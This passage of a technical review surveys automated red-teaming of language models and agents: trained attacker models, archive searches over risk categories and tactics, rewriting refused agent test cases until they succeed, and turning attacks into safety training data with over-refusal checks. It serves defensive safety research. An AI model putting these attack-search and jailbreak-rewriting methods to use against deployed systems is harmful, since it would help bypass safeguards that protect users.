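Dropping the learned estimate helped in every case, but the pairwise form was no better than the batch mean, which Bartoldson and colleagues had already used in 2025. Averaged over all pairs in a batch, the pairwise loss is exactly twice the batch-mean loss. For example, three test cases with f values of 1, 2 and 6 give losses of 9.33 and 4.67. The two versions should therefore train almost identically, so the gap of 8.5 points between their success rates probably shows how much chance affects these results.

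### Ignoring small reward differences

Using pairs makes it possible to ignore differences in reward that may be noise. Each reward is noisy because the target's responses vary, and a comparison combines the noise in two rewards. Kwon and colleagues skip any pair whose log rewards differ by 0.5 or less, meaning the larger reward is at most about 1.65 times the smaller. Scores of 0.96 and 0.83 differ by a factor of 1.16, so they would skip that pair.

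An attacker may write one of two equally good test cases 1,000 times as often as the other. Comparing the two directly would correct the imbalance, but the program skips that comparison, so the correction has to come through a third test case. Suppose test cases A, B and C have rewards of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2. The program doesn't compare A with B, but it compares each of them with C. Training moves A's probability towards 4.5 times C's and B's towards 4.25 times C's, which also brings the probabilities of A and B closer together.

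Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal attacker stays the same as long as chains of such comparisons connect all the test cases. Thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 worked best in their experiments. At a threshold of 7, the chains no longer connected all the test cases, and the attacker found far fewer distinct attacks, although its success rate barely changed.

Ignoring small differences raised the count from 108 to 121. The complete method's count varied by about as much between runs, so the benefit is uncertain. The Min-K cutoff had a much larger effect.

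### Making old failures stop paying

A GFlowNet can still spend most of its training on failures that are easy to find. *Active Attacks* deals with this by changing the target during training:

1. Train the attacker for 1,000 steps with the trajectory balance loss, and save the test cases that succeed.
2. Fine-tune the target to refuse the saved test cases.
3. Return the attacker to its starting point and empty the store it learns from, but keep the saved test cases.
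4. Repeat until training reaches 5,000 steps, then train a fresh attacker on everything saved.

In this version, the harm term of the reward is exp(harm/β), with β = 0.1. If fine-tuning lowers a test case's harm score from 0.9 to 0.1, its reward falls by a factor of about 3,000. A tactic that rarely works can then have a higher reward than the one that used to work best. The extra fine-tuning added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training.

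The researchers also applied the procedure to plain reinforcement learning and to a curiosity-driven method. Both produced stronger attackers in cross-attack tests, so the benefit does not depend on the GFlowNet loss. However, the experiments do not separate the effect of changing the target from the effect of resetting the attacker. Resetting may matter a lot, because Tava's attackers continued from round to round against a changing target, and their attacks still became less varied.

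The older GFlowNet looked fairly diverse by embedding distance, but all its test cases in one set of published examples asked for people's addresses or locations. Examples from *Active Attacks* on the same target covered six of Llama Guard 2's 11 hazard categories. Diversity rose over successive rounds and levelled off after about five.

### The numbers behind a 400-fold gain

The abstract of *Active Attacks* reports an improvement in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, "a relative gain greater than 400x". The two figures come from different attackers and different targets, not from one attacker before and after an improvement. A small Qwen model still failed on 31.28% of the new method's test cases after fine-tuning on ordinary GFlowNet test cases, and it failed on 0.07% of the GFlowNet test cases after fine-tuning on the new method's.

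The table gives success rates for all four targets before and after fine-tuning on the other method's test cases.

| Target | New method, before | New method, after | GFlowNet, before | GFlowNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77.4% | 31.3% | 90.7% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.6% | 23.8% | 98.6% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 26.2% | 98.3% | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 31.3% | 98.6% | 0.26% |

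The ratio is about 450 for Qwen, 120 for Mistral and 40 for Gemma, and it is undefined for Llama, whose denominator is zero. Qwen's denominator of 0.07% is about two successes in three runs of 1,024 test cases, so two more would have halved its ratio. The numerators for Qwen and Gemma also vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 26 percentage points for Qwen's 31.3% and 37 for Gemma's 26.2%.

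The difference in percentage points is a better summary. After safety training on GFlowNet test cases, each of the four targets still failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the new attacks, while after training on the new test cases, each failed on less than 1% of the GFlowNet attacks. This is reasonable evidence that the new sets cover more of the failures these attackers can find.

A model that refused everything would also score well on this test. The fine-tuned Qwen model did about as well as the original on six general benchmarks, so it had not become useless, but those benchmarks don't measure over-refusal. Over-refusal is a real risk here because one published test case that the judge counted as a success only asks how doctors treat tetanus.

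## Choosing topics and tactics before writing test cases

Novelty rewards and GFlowNets leave the choice of topic to the attacker model. A developer can instead start from a list of topics and tactics and look for a successful test case for each combination.

### The archive in Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted MAP-Elites, a search method that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best one overall. Their archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, by ten tactics, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A language model writes the starting prompts, and the search then repeats six steps:

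1. Pick a prompt at random from the archive as the parent.
2. Pick a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts score low for harm.
3. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the parent to fit the cell's risk category and then its tactic.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the target model.
6. Have a judge compare the response with the response to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful response keeps the cell.

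In step 2, the probability of picking a cell should be proportional to exp(−F/t), where F is the harm score of the cell's current prompt and t is a temperature. The published formula lacks the minus sign, so it would favour cells whose prompts already score high. With t = 0.5, a cell that scores 0.1 is about five times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.9.

Suppose the cell for fraud and role play holds prompt A, which gets a vague reply. In one round, the program picks prompt B from the cell for burglary and technical terms as the parent. The mutator changes B's topic to fraud and its framing to role play, producing prompt C. The judge finds the reply to C more harmful than the reply to A, so C replaces A in the archive.

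In the next round for this cell, the parent is prompt D, from the cell for hacking and slang. The target model refuses the rewritten version, E, so C stays in the cell. C can also serve as a parent for other cells, so an approach that works for fraud can spread to other topics.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Samvelyan and colleagues usually processed 16 prompts per round, so a run generated about 32,000 prompts and kept 100. The 92% covers only the prompts that were kept, so it is not comparable with the success rates of trained attackers, which count every attempt.

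On Llama 2, the search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or took parents only from the cell it was trying to improve. Taking parents from other cells therefore helps, but it can fill the grid with copies. Removing the similarity check in step 4 raised attack success from 92% to 99% and Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79, which means the prompts shared much more wording. The check compares a prompt only with its parent, so two prompts with the same parent can still resemble each other.

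Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing a prompt whenever a new one had a higher Llama Guard score. This version did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, as one would expect if the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes.

### Training attackers to fill a grid

Rainbow Teaming does not train the model that writes the prompts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained attackers to write for whichever cell the program assigns. Their grid crosses the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard 3 with 11 tactics, which makes 154 cells. The reward is

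reward = P(assigned category) × P(assigned tactic) × harm score

Llama Guard 3 supplies the harm score and the category probability, and a general-purpose model supplies the tactic probability. Suppose the assigned category is fraud and the assigned tactic is role play. A blunt request with a harm score of 0.9, a category probability of 0.8 and a tactic probability of 0.1 scores 0.07, the product of the three. A role-play request with a harm score of 0.7 and both probabilities at 0.9 scores 0.57, although its response is less harmful.

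The program divides the tactics among four attackers and reassigns them every 400 training steps, favouring the tactics each attacker already uses most. The attackers learn by the GFlowNet method of Lee and colleagues, but with a separate store of past prompts for each cell, so common successes cannot push out rare ones.

To compare methods, Wang and colleagues had judges sort each method's prompts into the grid and kept the most harmful prompt in each cell. They report archive coverage (the share of cells filled) and the QD-Score (the sum of the harm scores in the grid). The average harm scores in this table are the QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells.

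| Method | Coverage, Llama 3.1 8B | Coverage, Gemma 2 9B | Coverage, Qwen2.5 7B | Average harm (Llama, Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% | 0.52, 0.52, 0.85 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% | 0.72, 0.72, 0.78 |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% | 0.70, 0.67, 0.82 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with named cells | 75% | 83% | 82% | 0.55, 0.52, 0.80 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% | 0.69, 0.62, 0.86 |

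Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming filled 18 to 23 percentage points more of the grid of categories and tactics than the GFlowNet did, at a similar average harm score, so its advantage is almost entirely in coverage. Much of that coverage may come from telling the attacker which cell to write for. Supervised fine-tuning with the category and tactic named in the instruction covered at least as many cells as the GFlowNet without any reinforcement learning, though its prompts were less harmful on two of the three targets.

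Rainbow Teaming's low coverage is surprising, since its archives had a prompt in every cell. Samvelyan and colleagues file each prompt under the cell they prompted the mutator to write for. They checked topics with Llama Guard, which classified the response as violating the assigned risk category in 95% of cases on Llama 2. They did not check tactics in the same way, so the mutator may often have failed to apply them. Differences between the two teams' set-ups could also explain part of the gap.

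Wang and colleagues used the same judges to sort the prompts and to supply rewards during training, which could favour their method. They therefore had a different model relabel the tactics. The method's QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10% but remained well above the GFlowNet's. Llama Guard 3 still supplied the harm scores, so this check does not rule out attacks that exploit that model's mistakes.

### Thousands of goals, each with a scoring rule

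A cell such as "non-violent crimes by role play" still covers a wide range of requests. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI began with thousands of specific goals and generated a scoring rule for each. For prompt injections, they showed a language model a few examples and asked for 200 more. One harmless goal was to get a response that urged daily exercise, and its scoring rule was a yes-or-no question about whether the response did so. For jailbreaks, they had a model turn requests from an existing Anthropic dataset into goals and rules. During training, a model answers the rule's question about each response, and its probability of "yes" counts towards the reward.

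The goals supply variety, so they do not need to work as written. In the next step, reinforcement learning teaches an attacker to make them work. The attacker makes five attempts at each goal and sees its earlier attempts. The rewards are

first attempt = success × similarity to an example × length factor

later attempts = success × difference from earlier attempts × length factor

The example is a plain attempt at the goal, so the similarity term discourages the attacker from drifting towards one favourite request. The difference term is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. The full method removes the intent from the embeddings before calculating that similarity. Because the terms are multiplied, a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on another. A near copy with a success score of 0.9 and a difference of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.09, while a new approach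 that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36.

The table shows results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal. Results for the trained attackers are also averaged over three training runs.

| Attacker | Flagged by moderation classifier | Met assigned goal | Diversity | Diversity after removing intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | Not reported | 0.24 | 0.67 |
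| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals and rules, single attempt | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Repeated attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Repeated attempts, intent removed from reward | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Adding goals and rules made the attacks far more varied than plain reinforcement learning did, though somewhat less successful. Rewarding repeated attempts increased variety further, but the share of attacks that met the assigned goal fell from 15% to 3%.

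The success reward that Beutel and colleagues used for jailbreaks probably contributed to this, because it averaged the scores from the scoring rule and the moderation classifier. An attack that had nothing to do with its goal could still earn 0.5 if the classifier gave it the top score. Multiplying the scores, as Wang and colleagues do, would have given that attack a reward of zero, but few attacks would then have earned any reward early in training.

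Prompt injections are a better test of the method, because no general classifier can recognize them and success depends only on the scoring rule. The untrained attacker met 2% of the goals held out from training, the single-attempt version met 32%, and the repeated-attempt version met 42%, or 35% with intent removed from the reward. The trained versions had diversity of 0.20 to 0.21, close to the untrained attacker's 0.23. Diversity after removing intent was 0.56 for the single-attempt version and 0.50 and 0.62 for the two repeated-attempt versions. Runs of the same version varied by as much as 0.15, so the benefit of rewarding different attempts is uncertain here.

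### From risk domains to personas

In TRIDENT, Wu and colleagues get from broad topics to specific requests by inventing people who might make them. The route has five steps:

1. Start from 14 risk domains, again the hazard categories of Llama Guard 3.
2. Have a language model without safety training write scenarios for each domain.
3. Have it invent personas for each scenario, with occupations, personalities and life experiences.
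4. Have it invent further personas with connections to those people.
5. Have it play each persona and write the harmful requests that person might make.

In the domain of code abuse, for example, the model might invent a hacker and then a reclusive developer who supplies the hacker with tools. The developer's requests may fall outside the original domain. A politician and a criminal also phrase requests differently, so using personas varies the wording as well as the intent.

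This route produced 26,311 requests that do not use special tactics. It does not involve searching for failures, so a target model may already refuse many of these requests. Wu and colleagues made a second set of 18,773 by rewriting requests with six published jailbreak methods. They picked one rewritten version at random and kept it only if it got past Llama 3.1 8B.

The second set covers tactics less evenly than the first covers intents. Of the ten tactics that Wu and colleagues counted, three each appeared in at most 11% of the test cases, while the most common appeared in 61%. In WildBreak, an older dataset that researchers built by collecting and combining tactics, each of the ten appeared in at least 16%. A program that chooses at random from a short list of rewriting methods can therefore still cover tactics unevenly.

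### Test cases for agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a web browser. Two differently worded prompts may lead it to take the same actions, so wording is a poor guide to whether test cases reveal different failures.

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires test cases to differ in the sequence of tool calls they should cause or in the source of the risk. A language model first reads a description of the agent's tools and breaks a risk category, such as leaking private information, into specific outcomes, such as leaking a password. It then writes several test cases for each outcome, and it is shown the earlier ones so that it can make each new one different. For example, an agent might leak a password because the user asks for it or because a malicious website does.

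For each agent and risk category, the model listed six outcomes and wrote five test cases for each outcome. On average, the 30 test cases contained 28.4 different sequences of tool calls. The average fell to 18.3 when the model could not see its earlier test cases, and to 15.6 when it also skipped the list of outcomes.

Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed benchmark, had 5.8 different sequences, but it had only about seven test cases per agent and category. When Zhou and colleagues cut their set to the same size, it had 6.6 different sequences, so most of their advantage over the benchmark came from writing more test cases.

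If the agent refuses a test case, another model rewrites it up to three times, using a record of what the agent did. Training rewards the rewriter for preserving the outcome and the tool sequence, to keep the variety from the earlier step. Against GPT-5-mini, rewriting turned 49.7% of the refused test cases into successes and brought total success to 74.7%, which implies that about half of the test cases succeeded without rewriting.

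*T-MAP* (2026) extends the archive method to agents, using a grid of eight risk categories by eight tactics. Before each rewrite, a model analyses why the parent prompt worked and why the cell's current prompt failed. The program also keeps a graph of which tool calls tend to succeed after which others, which the mutator uses to avoid sequences that usually end in errors. A judge then examines the agent's actions, and an attack counts as realized only if the agent completes the harmful task.

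In tests on GPT-5-mini with five sets of tools, agents completed the harmful task for 57.8% of the prompts in T-MAP's final archive, compared with 32.5% for an ordinary archive search modelled on Rainbow Teaming. About 44% of the ordinary search's prompts got past a refusal but ended in an error or a partly completed task, compared with 30% of T-MAP's. T-MAP also found an average of 21.8 different successful tool sequences, while the ordinary search found 12.8. All the tests ran in sandboxes, without the permission checks and user confirmations that real products often have.

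### What high coverage can hide

*T-MAP* warns that archive coverage is "not a definitive measure of true diversity", because an attacker could fill most of a grid by applying different tactics to a single sequence of tool calls. In the paper's own results, a success rate of 57.8% means that about 37 of the 64 cells held a successful attack. There were only 21.8 different sequences, so at least 15 of those cells must have repeated a sequence from another cell. Some of these repeats may still be useful, since an agent can send a threat and a scam with the same email tool.

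When categories overlap, one prompt can fit several cells, so it is easier to produce test cases that differ only superficially. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests agents for prompt injection, measures coverage against a fixed catalogue of techniques and notes that the categories in two other lists overlap.

A search can also fill a high share of cells but have a low success rate. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compared an archive search with PAIR, a method that repeatedly revises a prompt after seeing how the target responds. On one target, PAIR filled 395 cells and the archive search 227. But the target's failures scored above 0.5 in 73 of PAIR's cells, compared with 146 of the archive search's. The number of successful cells also depends on the judge. When Samvelyan and colleagues built archives of cybersecurity attacks, an automated judge counted every prompt as a success, while human experts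 put the rate between 80% and 94%, depending on the target.

High coverage also does not limit how severe the remaining failures can be. Shihab and Afrin (2026) prove this in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* for a grid in which some cells have been repaired. They also simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities and repaired each cell that the search reached. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the severity of the worst remaining cell. At 96%, the worst remaining cell was still 62% as severe as the worst in the original grid. A developer who has fixed 96 of 100 cells may still have missed the most dangerous failure.

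### Categories nobody listed

A search can fill every cell in the grid and still miss a kind of harm that the grid leaves out. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". In their simulations, instructions that named a broad domain or one specific harm led to more successful attacks than instructions that named something in between. This is a reason to attach specific goals to each row of a grid, as Zhou and colleagues do with outcomes, although the simulations covered only three domains.

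Fixed lists can also lose their value once defenders know them. Practitioners in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organizations, report that defence teams often strengthen a system against the listed categories in advance. A grid built from those categories may then reveal few failures while the system remains weak elsewhere.

TRIDENT uses connected personas to try to find harms outside the starting list, and Wu and colleagues found that its requests were spread more evenly over 100 categories than those in older datasets. But they then discarded every request that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe. That classifier uses the same 14 categories they started from, so it may have removed some of the unfamiliar harms that the personas had produced.

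*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by similarities in their text instead of using a preset list, so a new kind of attack can form its own group. But the groups are not named in advance, so a developer cannot check which ones are empty.

### What named cells make visible

An empty cell identifies a particular combination to investigate, which a low embedding distance does not. Mitra (2026) argues in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* that labelled cells also help a safety team sort attacks and plan defences. Mitra's search filled only 36 of 216 cells, a gap that a list of successful prompts would not have revealed.

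An empty or low-scoring cell still needs an explanation. Mitra's map uses the same dark shading for combinations the search never tried and combinations the target consistently refused. Some cells may also have been impossible to fill, because one axis of the grid was prompt length and the program built its prompts from templates.

Shihab and Afrin therefore keep separate counts of the cells a search has tried, the cells where it found a verified failure, and the cells where the target withstands another attack after repair. Suppose a developer has tried 95 of 100 cells and found failures in 60. The developer still has to try the other five, and needs to test the 35 cells where no failure was found with a stronger attacker before treating the target as safe there.

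A developer can check the same grid for missing categories by sorting outside material into it, such as user reports or test cases from an attacker that had no assigned topics. Anything that fits no cell, or only a vague one, may need a new row or column.

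## Filtering test cases and pairing them with safe responses

A search or a trained attacker model can leave a developer with thousands of candidate test cases, including failures, copies and harmless requests. Turning them into a training set takes seven steps:

1. Rescore each test case with a second judge and fresh responses from the target model.
2. Drop test cases that fail the fluency rule for their kind of text.
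3. Remove near-duplicates.
4. Group the rest into clusters and cap the number kept from each.
5. Write a safe response to each test case.
6. Add harmless prompts with helpful answers, including some that look like attacks.
7. Set aside every test case that uses certain tactics, and use those only for testing.

### Rescoring success and checking the request

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, rescored 5,000 attacks from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, by sampling 64 responses to each from Llama 3 8B. They counted a response as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers classified it as harmful. Of the attacks, 2,607 never drew a harmful response, 2,388 sometimes did, and five always did.

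Many of those 2,388 were very weak. In the weaker half, 39% drew a harmful response exactly once in 64 attempts. A single harmful verdict may be the judge's mistake, and even if it is correct, the model has little harmful behaviour to fix. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained on the stronger half, which drew harmful responses at least 9% of the time.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper behind WildJailbreak, describes how a language model rewrote plain harmful requests using tactics collected from real users. Rewriting can lose the original request or its harmful content, so the researchers filtered out versions that were off topic or low risk. In their tests on one target, this filtering cut the average number of attempts per successful attack from 3.6 to 2.5. A developer can keep the harmless versions that were filtered out and pair them with helpful answers in step 6.

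The fluency check then applies a separate cutoff to each language and kind of text.

### Removing duplicates and capping clusters

Detecting near-duplicates requires a stricter similarity threshold than clustering. Tava counts two test cases for the same request as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is above 0.95, while Kwon and colleagues form clusters at 0.7. If a cap limits each cluster to a few test cases and near-duplicates aren't removed, those few could all be copies of one text.

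Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 candidates, and 5,000 pass the success and fluency checks. None are near-duplicates, and they form 200 clusters. The largest cluster has 3,000 test cases, and the other 199 hold the remaining 2,000, with at most 20 in each. With a cap of 20 per cluster, the developer keeps 20 test cases from the largest cluster and all 2,000 from the others.

| Cap per cluster | Test cases kept | Share from the largest cluster |
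|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 60% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 20% |
| 100 | 2,100 | 5% |
| 20 | 2,020 | 1% |

If the smaller clusters are all about the same size, the cap of 20 raises the effective number of clusters from about 16 to about 200. A cap of one would discard useful examples, because a model can learn more from several variants of an attack than from one.

Embeddings mostly reflect intent, so the cluster of 3,000 test cases may contain one request made using many different tactics. Picking 20 at random could miss the rarer tactics. Labeling the tactics first and choosing the 20 from across them is safer.

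Capping also makes judging errors more common among the remaining test cases. If 100 of the 5,000 test cases are false successes and all are in small clusters, capping raises their share from 2% to 5%. This is a reason to rescore before capping and to have people read a sample afterwards.

### Writing the safe responses

Published methods train models on very different responses. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 50 stock refusals, while Kwon and colleagues used one fixed refusal for every test case. For TRIDENT, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reason about each request, point out what was harmful, cite the relevant ethical or legal principles, and offer constructive help.

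| Recipe | Harmful examples | Safe response | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (DiveR-CT) | Test cases scoring above 0.5 | One of 50 stock refusals, at random | Two ordinary instructions per attack |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,024 test cases | Refusal written by the target when told to refuse | None described |
| Kwon and colleagues (Stable-GFlowNet) | Generated test cases, plus the prompts that first trained the attacker | One fixed refusal | None described |
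| Wu and colleagues (TRIDENT) | 3,000 in the main comparison | Reasoned, helpful response | None described |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 50,000 attacks and 50,000 plain requests | Detailed refusal of the plain request | 100,000, half of them attack-like, plus 300,000 general instructions |
| Gupta and colleagues | About 1,200 attacks | The target's own safe response to the same attack | One attack-like prompt per attack |
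| Tava | Up to 64 attacks per round | Short refusal, preferred over the harmful answer | Up to 32 ordinary prompts per round |

A fixed refusal takes almost no effort to produce, but the target model can learn to give it without distinguishing one request from another. A reasoned response ties the refusal to something specific in the request and offers the user a next step. It takes more effort to produce, and the developer has to check that the attack did not work on the model that wrote it.

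WildJailbreak's developers avoided that risk by generating a refusal to each plain request and attaching it to the disguised versions. Gupta and colleagues picked one of the target's own safe responses at random, which keeps the training text close to how the model already writes. Their method works only if the target sometimes responds safely to an attack, so they had to drop the five attacks that always succeeded and would lose many more with a weaker target.

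Tava used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For attacks, the preferred response was a short refusal and the other was the harmful answer. To discourage over-refusal, Tava also used harmless prompts, with the original target's answer preferred over a refusal.

General training data can undermine any safety-training recipe. WildJailbreak's developers found responses in a popular instruction dataset that began with a refusal and then complied, so they removed every response containing a refusal before adding their own.

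### How responses can hide the effect of prompts

If two training sets differ in both prompts and responses, a difference in the trained models' safety could come from either. Wu and colleagues compared TRIDENT with six older datasets by training the same Llama model on 3,000 examples from each. Four of the older datasets contained only prompts, so they wrote responses for these with their own method. The other two, including the crowdworkers' attacks from Ganguli and colleagues, kept their original responses.

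Those two datasets came last, with an ASR of 32% and 19% after training, averaged over seven benchmarks, compared with 10% to 17% for the four with new responses. Their prompts may be worse, but their responses probably account for part of the gap. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests this is because such datasets often mark one of two responses as preferred, and the preferred response may only be the less bad of the two.

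To avoid this problem, Gupta and colleagues chose one safe response for each attack and reused it in every training set. A model trained on the hardest half of the attacks therefore differed from one trained on a random half only in which attacks its training set included.

Even then, blanket refusal can hide the effect of the prompts. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B on attacks alone, its ASR on WildJailbreak fell to about 1% with either half, so the choice of attacks seemed not to matter. After they added harmless prompts, the model stopped refusing nearly everything that looked like an attack, and the ASR was 3.4% with the hardest half and 6.8% with the random half.

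### Measuring over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (2024) counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer was possible, as it is for a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The usual measure is

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused / harmless prompts tested

*XSTest* (2023) provides 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a harmless second meaning, such as "killing" a Python process. A model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so the test also includes 200 unsafe contrasts made with minimal edits, such as replacing the process with a person. The contrasts mainly detect indiscriminate compliance and are not a full safety test.

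With 25 questions per type, one refusal changes that type's refusal rate by four percentage points. *OR-Bench* is much larger because a program generates its prompts. It has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a subset that is hard even for strong models. It also has a set of toxic prompts that a safe model should refuse.

Counting stock refusal phrases detects refusals well in a model trained on one fixed refusal, but it can miss a polite response that declines in other words. A model trained on reasoned responses could therefore appear to refuse less often than it does.

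### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

XSTest's questions are single sentences, while many attacks are long and involve role play or invented scenarios. A model can learn to refuse prompts in the style of these attacks without becoming more cautious about short questions. The WildJailbreak researchers showed this by training Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of their dataset, then testing it on XSTest's safe questions and on 250 harmless prompts written in the style of attacks.

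| Part of WildJailbreak used in training | XSTest safe questions refused | Attack-like harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of prompt | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only, plain and disguised | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Disguised harmful prompts only | 7.2% | 54.8% |

The XSTest results for the first two models differ by only three questions. The third model did best on XSTest even though it refused more than half of the attack-like harmless prompts. A developer who relied on XSTest would have missed these refusals.

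Gupta and colleagues found the same problem in 2026 with a model that already had safety training. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

| Training data | ASR on WildJailbreak | Attack-like harmless prompts refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22% and 20% | 5% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 84% and 80% | 32% |
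| Random attacks | 3.1% | 79% and 74% | 36% |
| Hardest attacks and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49% and 51% | 14% |
| Random attacks and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30% and 40% | 17% |

Adding one harmless but attack-like prompt for each attack removed much of the over-refusal but raised the attack success rate (ASR) by three to five percentage points. On another benchmark, WildGuardMix, the model trained on random attacks and harmless prompts had an ASR of 4.4%, higher than the original model's 3.2%.

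Training on the hardest attacks made the model safer than training on random ones, but it also caused more over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues suggest that easier attacks help the model make finer distinctions. A developer who keeps only the most successful test cases will therefore probably need more harmless prompts to balance them.

### How many harmless prompts to add

Both experiments used equal numbers of attacks and attack-like harmless prompts, but over-refusal after training was 1.6% in the WildJailbreak experiment and 30% to 51% in the later one, so the ratio alone does not determine over-refusal. The WildJailbreak model was trained on 50,000 attack-like harmless prompts, compared with about 1,200 in the later experiment, along with 300,000 general instructions. It also started without any safety training, whereas the later model started out refusing about a fifth of attack-like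 harmless prompts.

The kind of harmless prompt can matter more than the number. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests a model was learning to refuse, removing the harm and keeping everything else. They compared the resulting 248 harmless prompts with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, using a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed.

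| Harmless training data | General questions refused | Maths problems refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | ASR on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| 22,000 ordinary instructions | 57% | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 248 matched prompts | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The matched prompts greatly reduced over-refusal but made the model modestly less safe. Refusing 96% of school maths problems is unusually extreme, so the training settings probably made ordinary instructions look weaker than they are. But matching the prompts closely also helped in a separate comparison. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with looser rewrites that dropped some details, refusals of general questions rose from 21% to as much as 60%.

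A reasonable starting point is one matched or attack-like harmless prompt for each attack, plus ordinary instructions to protect the model's general abilities. For the 2,020 test cases in the example, this means 2,020 attack-like harmless prompts and, at the two-to-one ratio that Zhao and colleagues used, 4,040 ordinary instructions. The developer can then add more of whichever kind the model still refuses.

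### Holding out whole tactics

A random split would put test cases from the same cluster in both the training and test sets, so the model could pass by recognizing cases similar to those it trained on. Tava divided AdvBench's harmful requests into 286 for training, 26 for checks during development and 208 for final testing. This split tests whether safety carries over to new requests, but the same tactics can still appear in both training and testing.

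Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on attacks generated with a single rewriting method. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 41% to 12% on a benchmark rewritten with the same method, but rose from 44% to 49% on a different benchmark rewritten with another method.

Suppose the 2,020 test cases in the example use ten tactics, and the developer reserves two of those tactics for testing. The training set must exclude any test case that uses either one, even if it also uses one of the other eight. If that removes 320 test cases, 1,700 remain for training. The developer should also hold out harmless prompts that use the same two tactics. Otherwise, a model that refuses every prompt in an unfamiliar format would appear to resist the new tactics perfectly.

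### Signs of a bad set

The clearest warning is a model that refuses because of one word or format. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers, and even ordinary words can become one. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video can turn the phrase "can you help me" and the harmless task of making a video into triggers.

They tested this with the sanitized versions of the training requests. Before safety training, their Llama model refused 4% of these harmless prompts, and after training on refusals alone it refused all of them. When training was weighted mostly toward ordinary instructions, it still refused 71%. Any developer can run the same test by removing the harm from a sample of training requests and checking whether the model answers the harmless versions.

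Before training, developers can check the data for any word, language or format that appears in hundreds of attacks and almost no harmless examples. Such a feature predicts a refusal almost perfectly, so the model may learn to refuse whenever it appears. For example, a model trained to refuse the "invisible" questions from Perez and colleagues' attacker might well refuse innocent questions about invisible ink. Quotas for Swahili or encoded text carry the same risk, so the data also needs harmless examples in Swahili and in encoded text.

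After training, the developer should measure over-refusal separately for each format and topic. Tava allowed the over-refusal rate to rise by up to five percentage points, and none of the three runs exceeded that. But the check used only 56 ordinary instructions, so the largest rise, 3.6 points, was two extra refusals. None of the prompts were chosen to look like attacks, so a model that had learned to refuse all role play could have passed.

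## Testing whether better test cases produce safer models

Researchers look for successful, varied and fluent test cases because a model trained on them should fail less often. To check this, they train copies of one target model on different sets of test cases and then attack each copy. The attacks usually come from the methods being compared or from public benchmarks.

### Cross-attack tests

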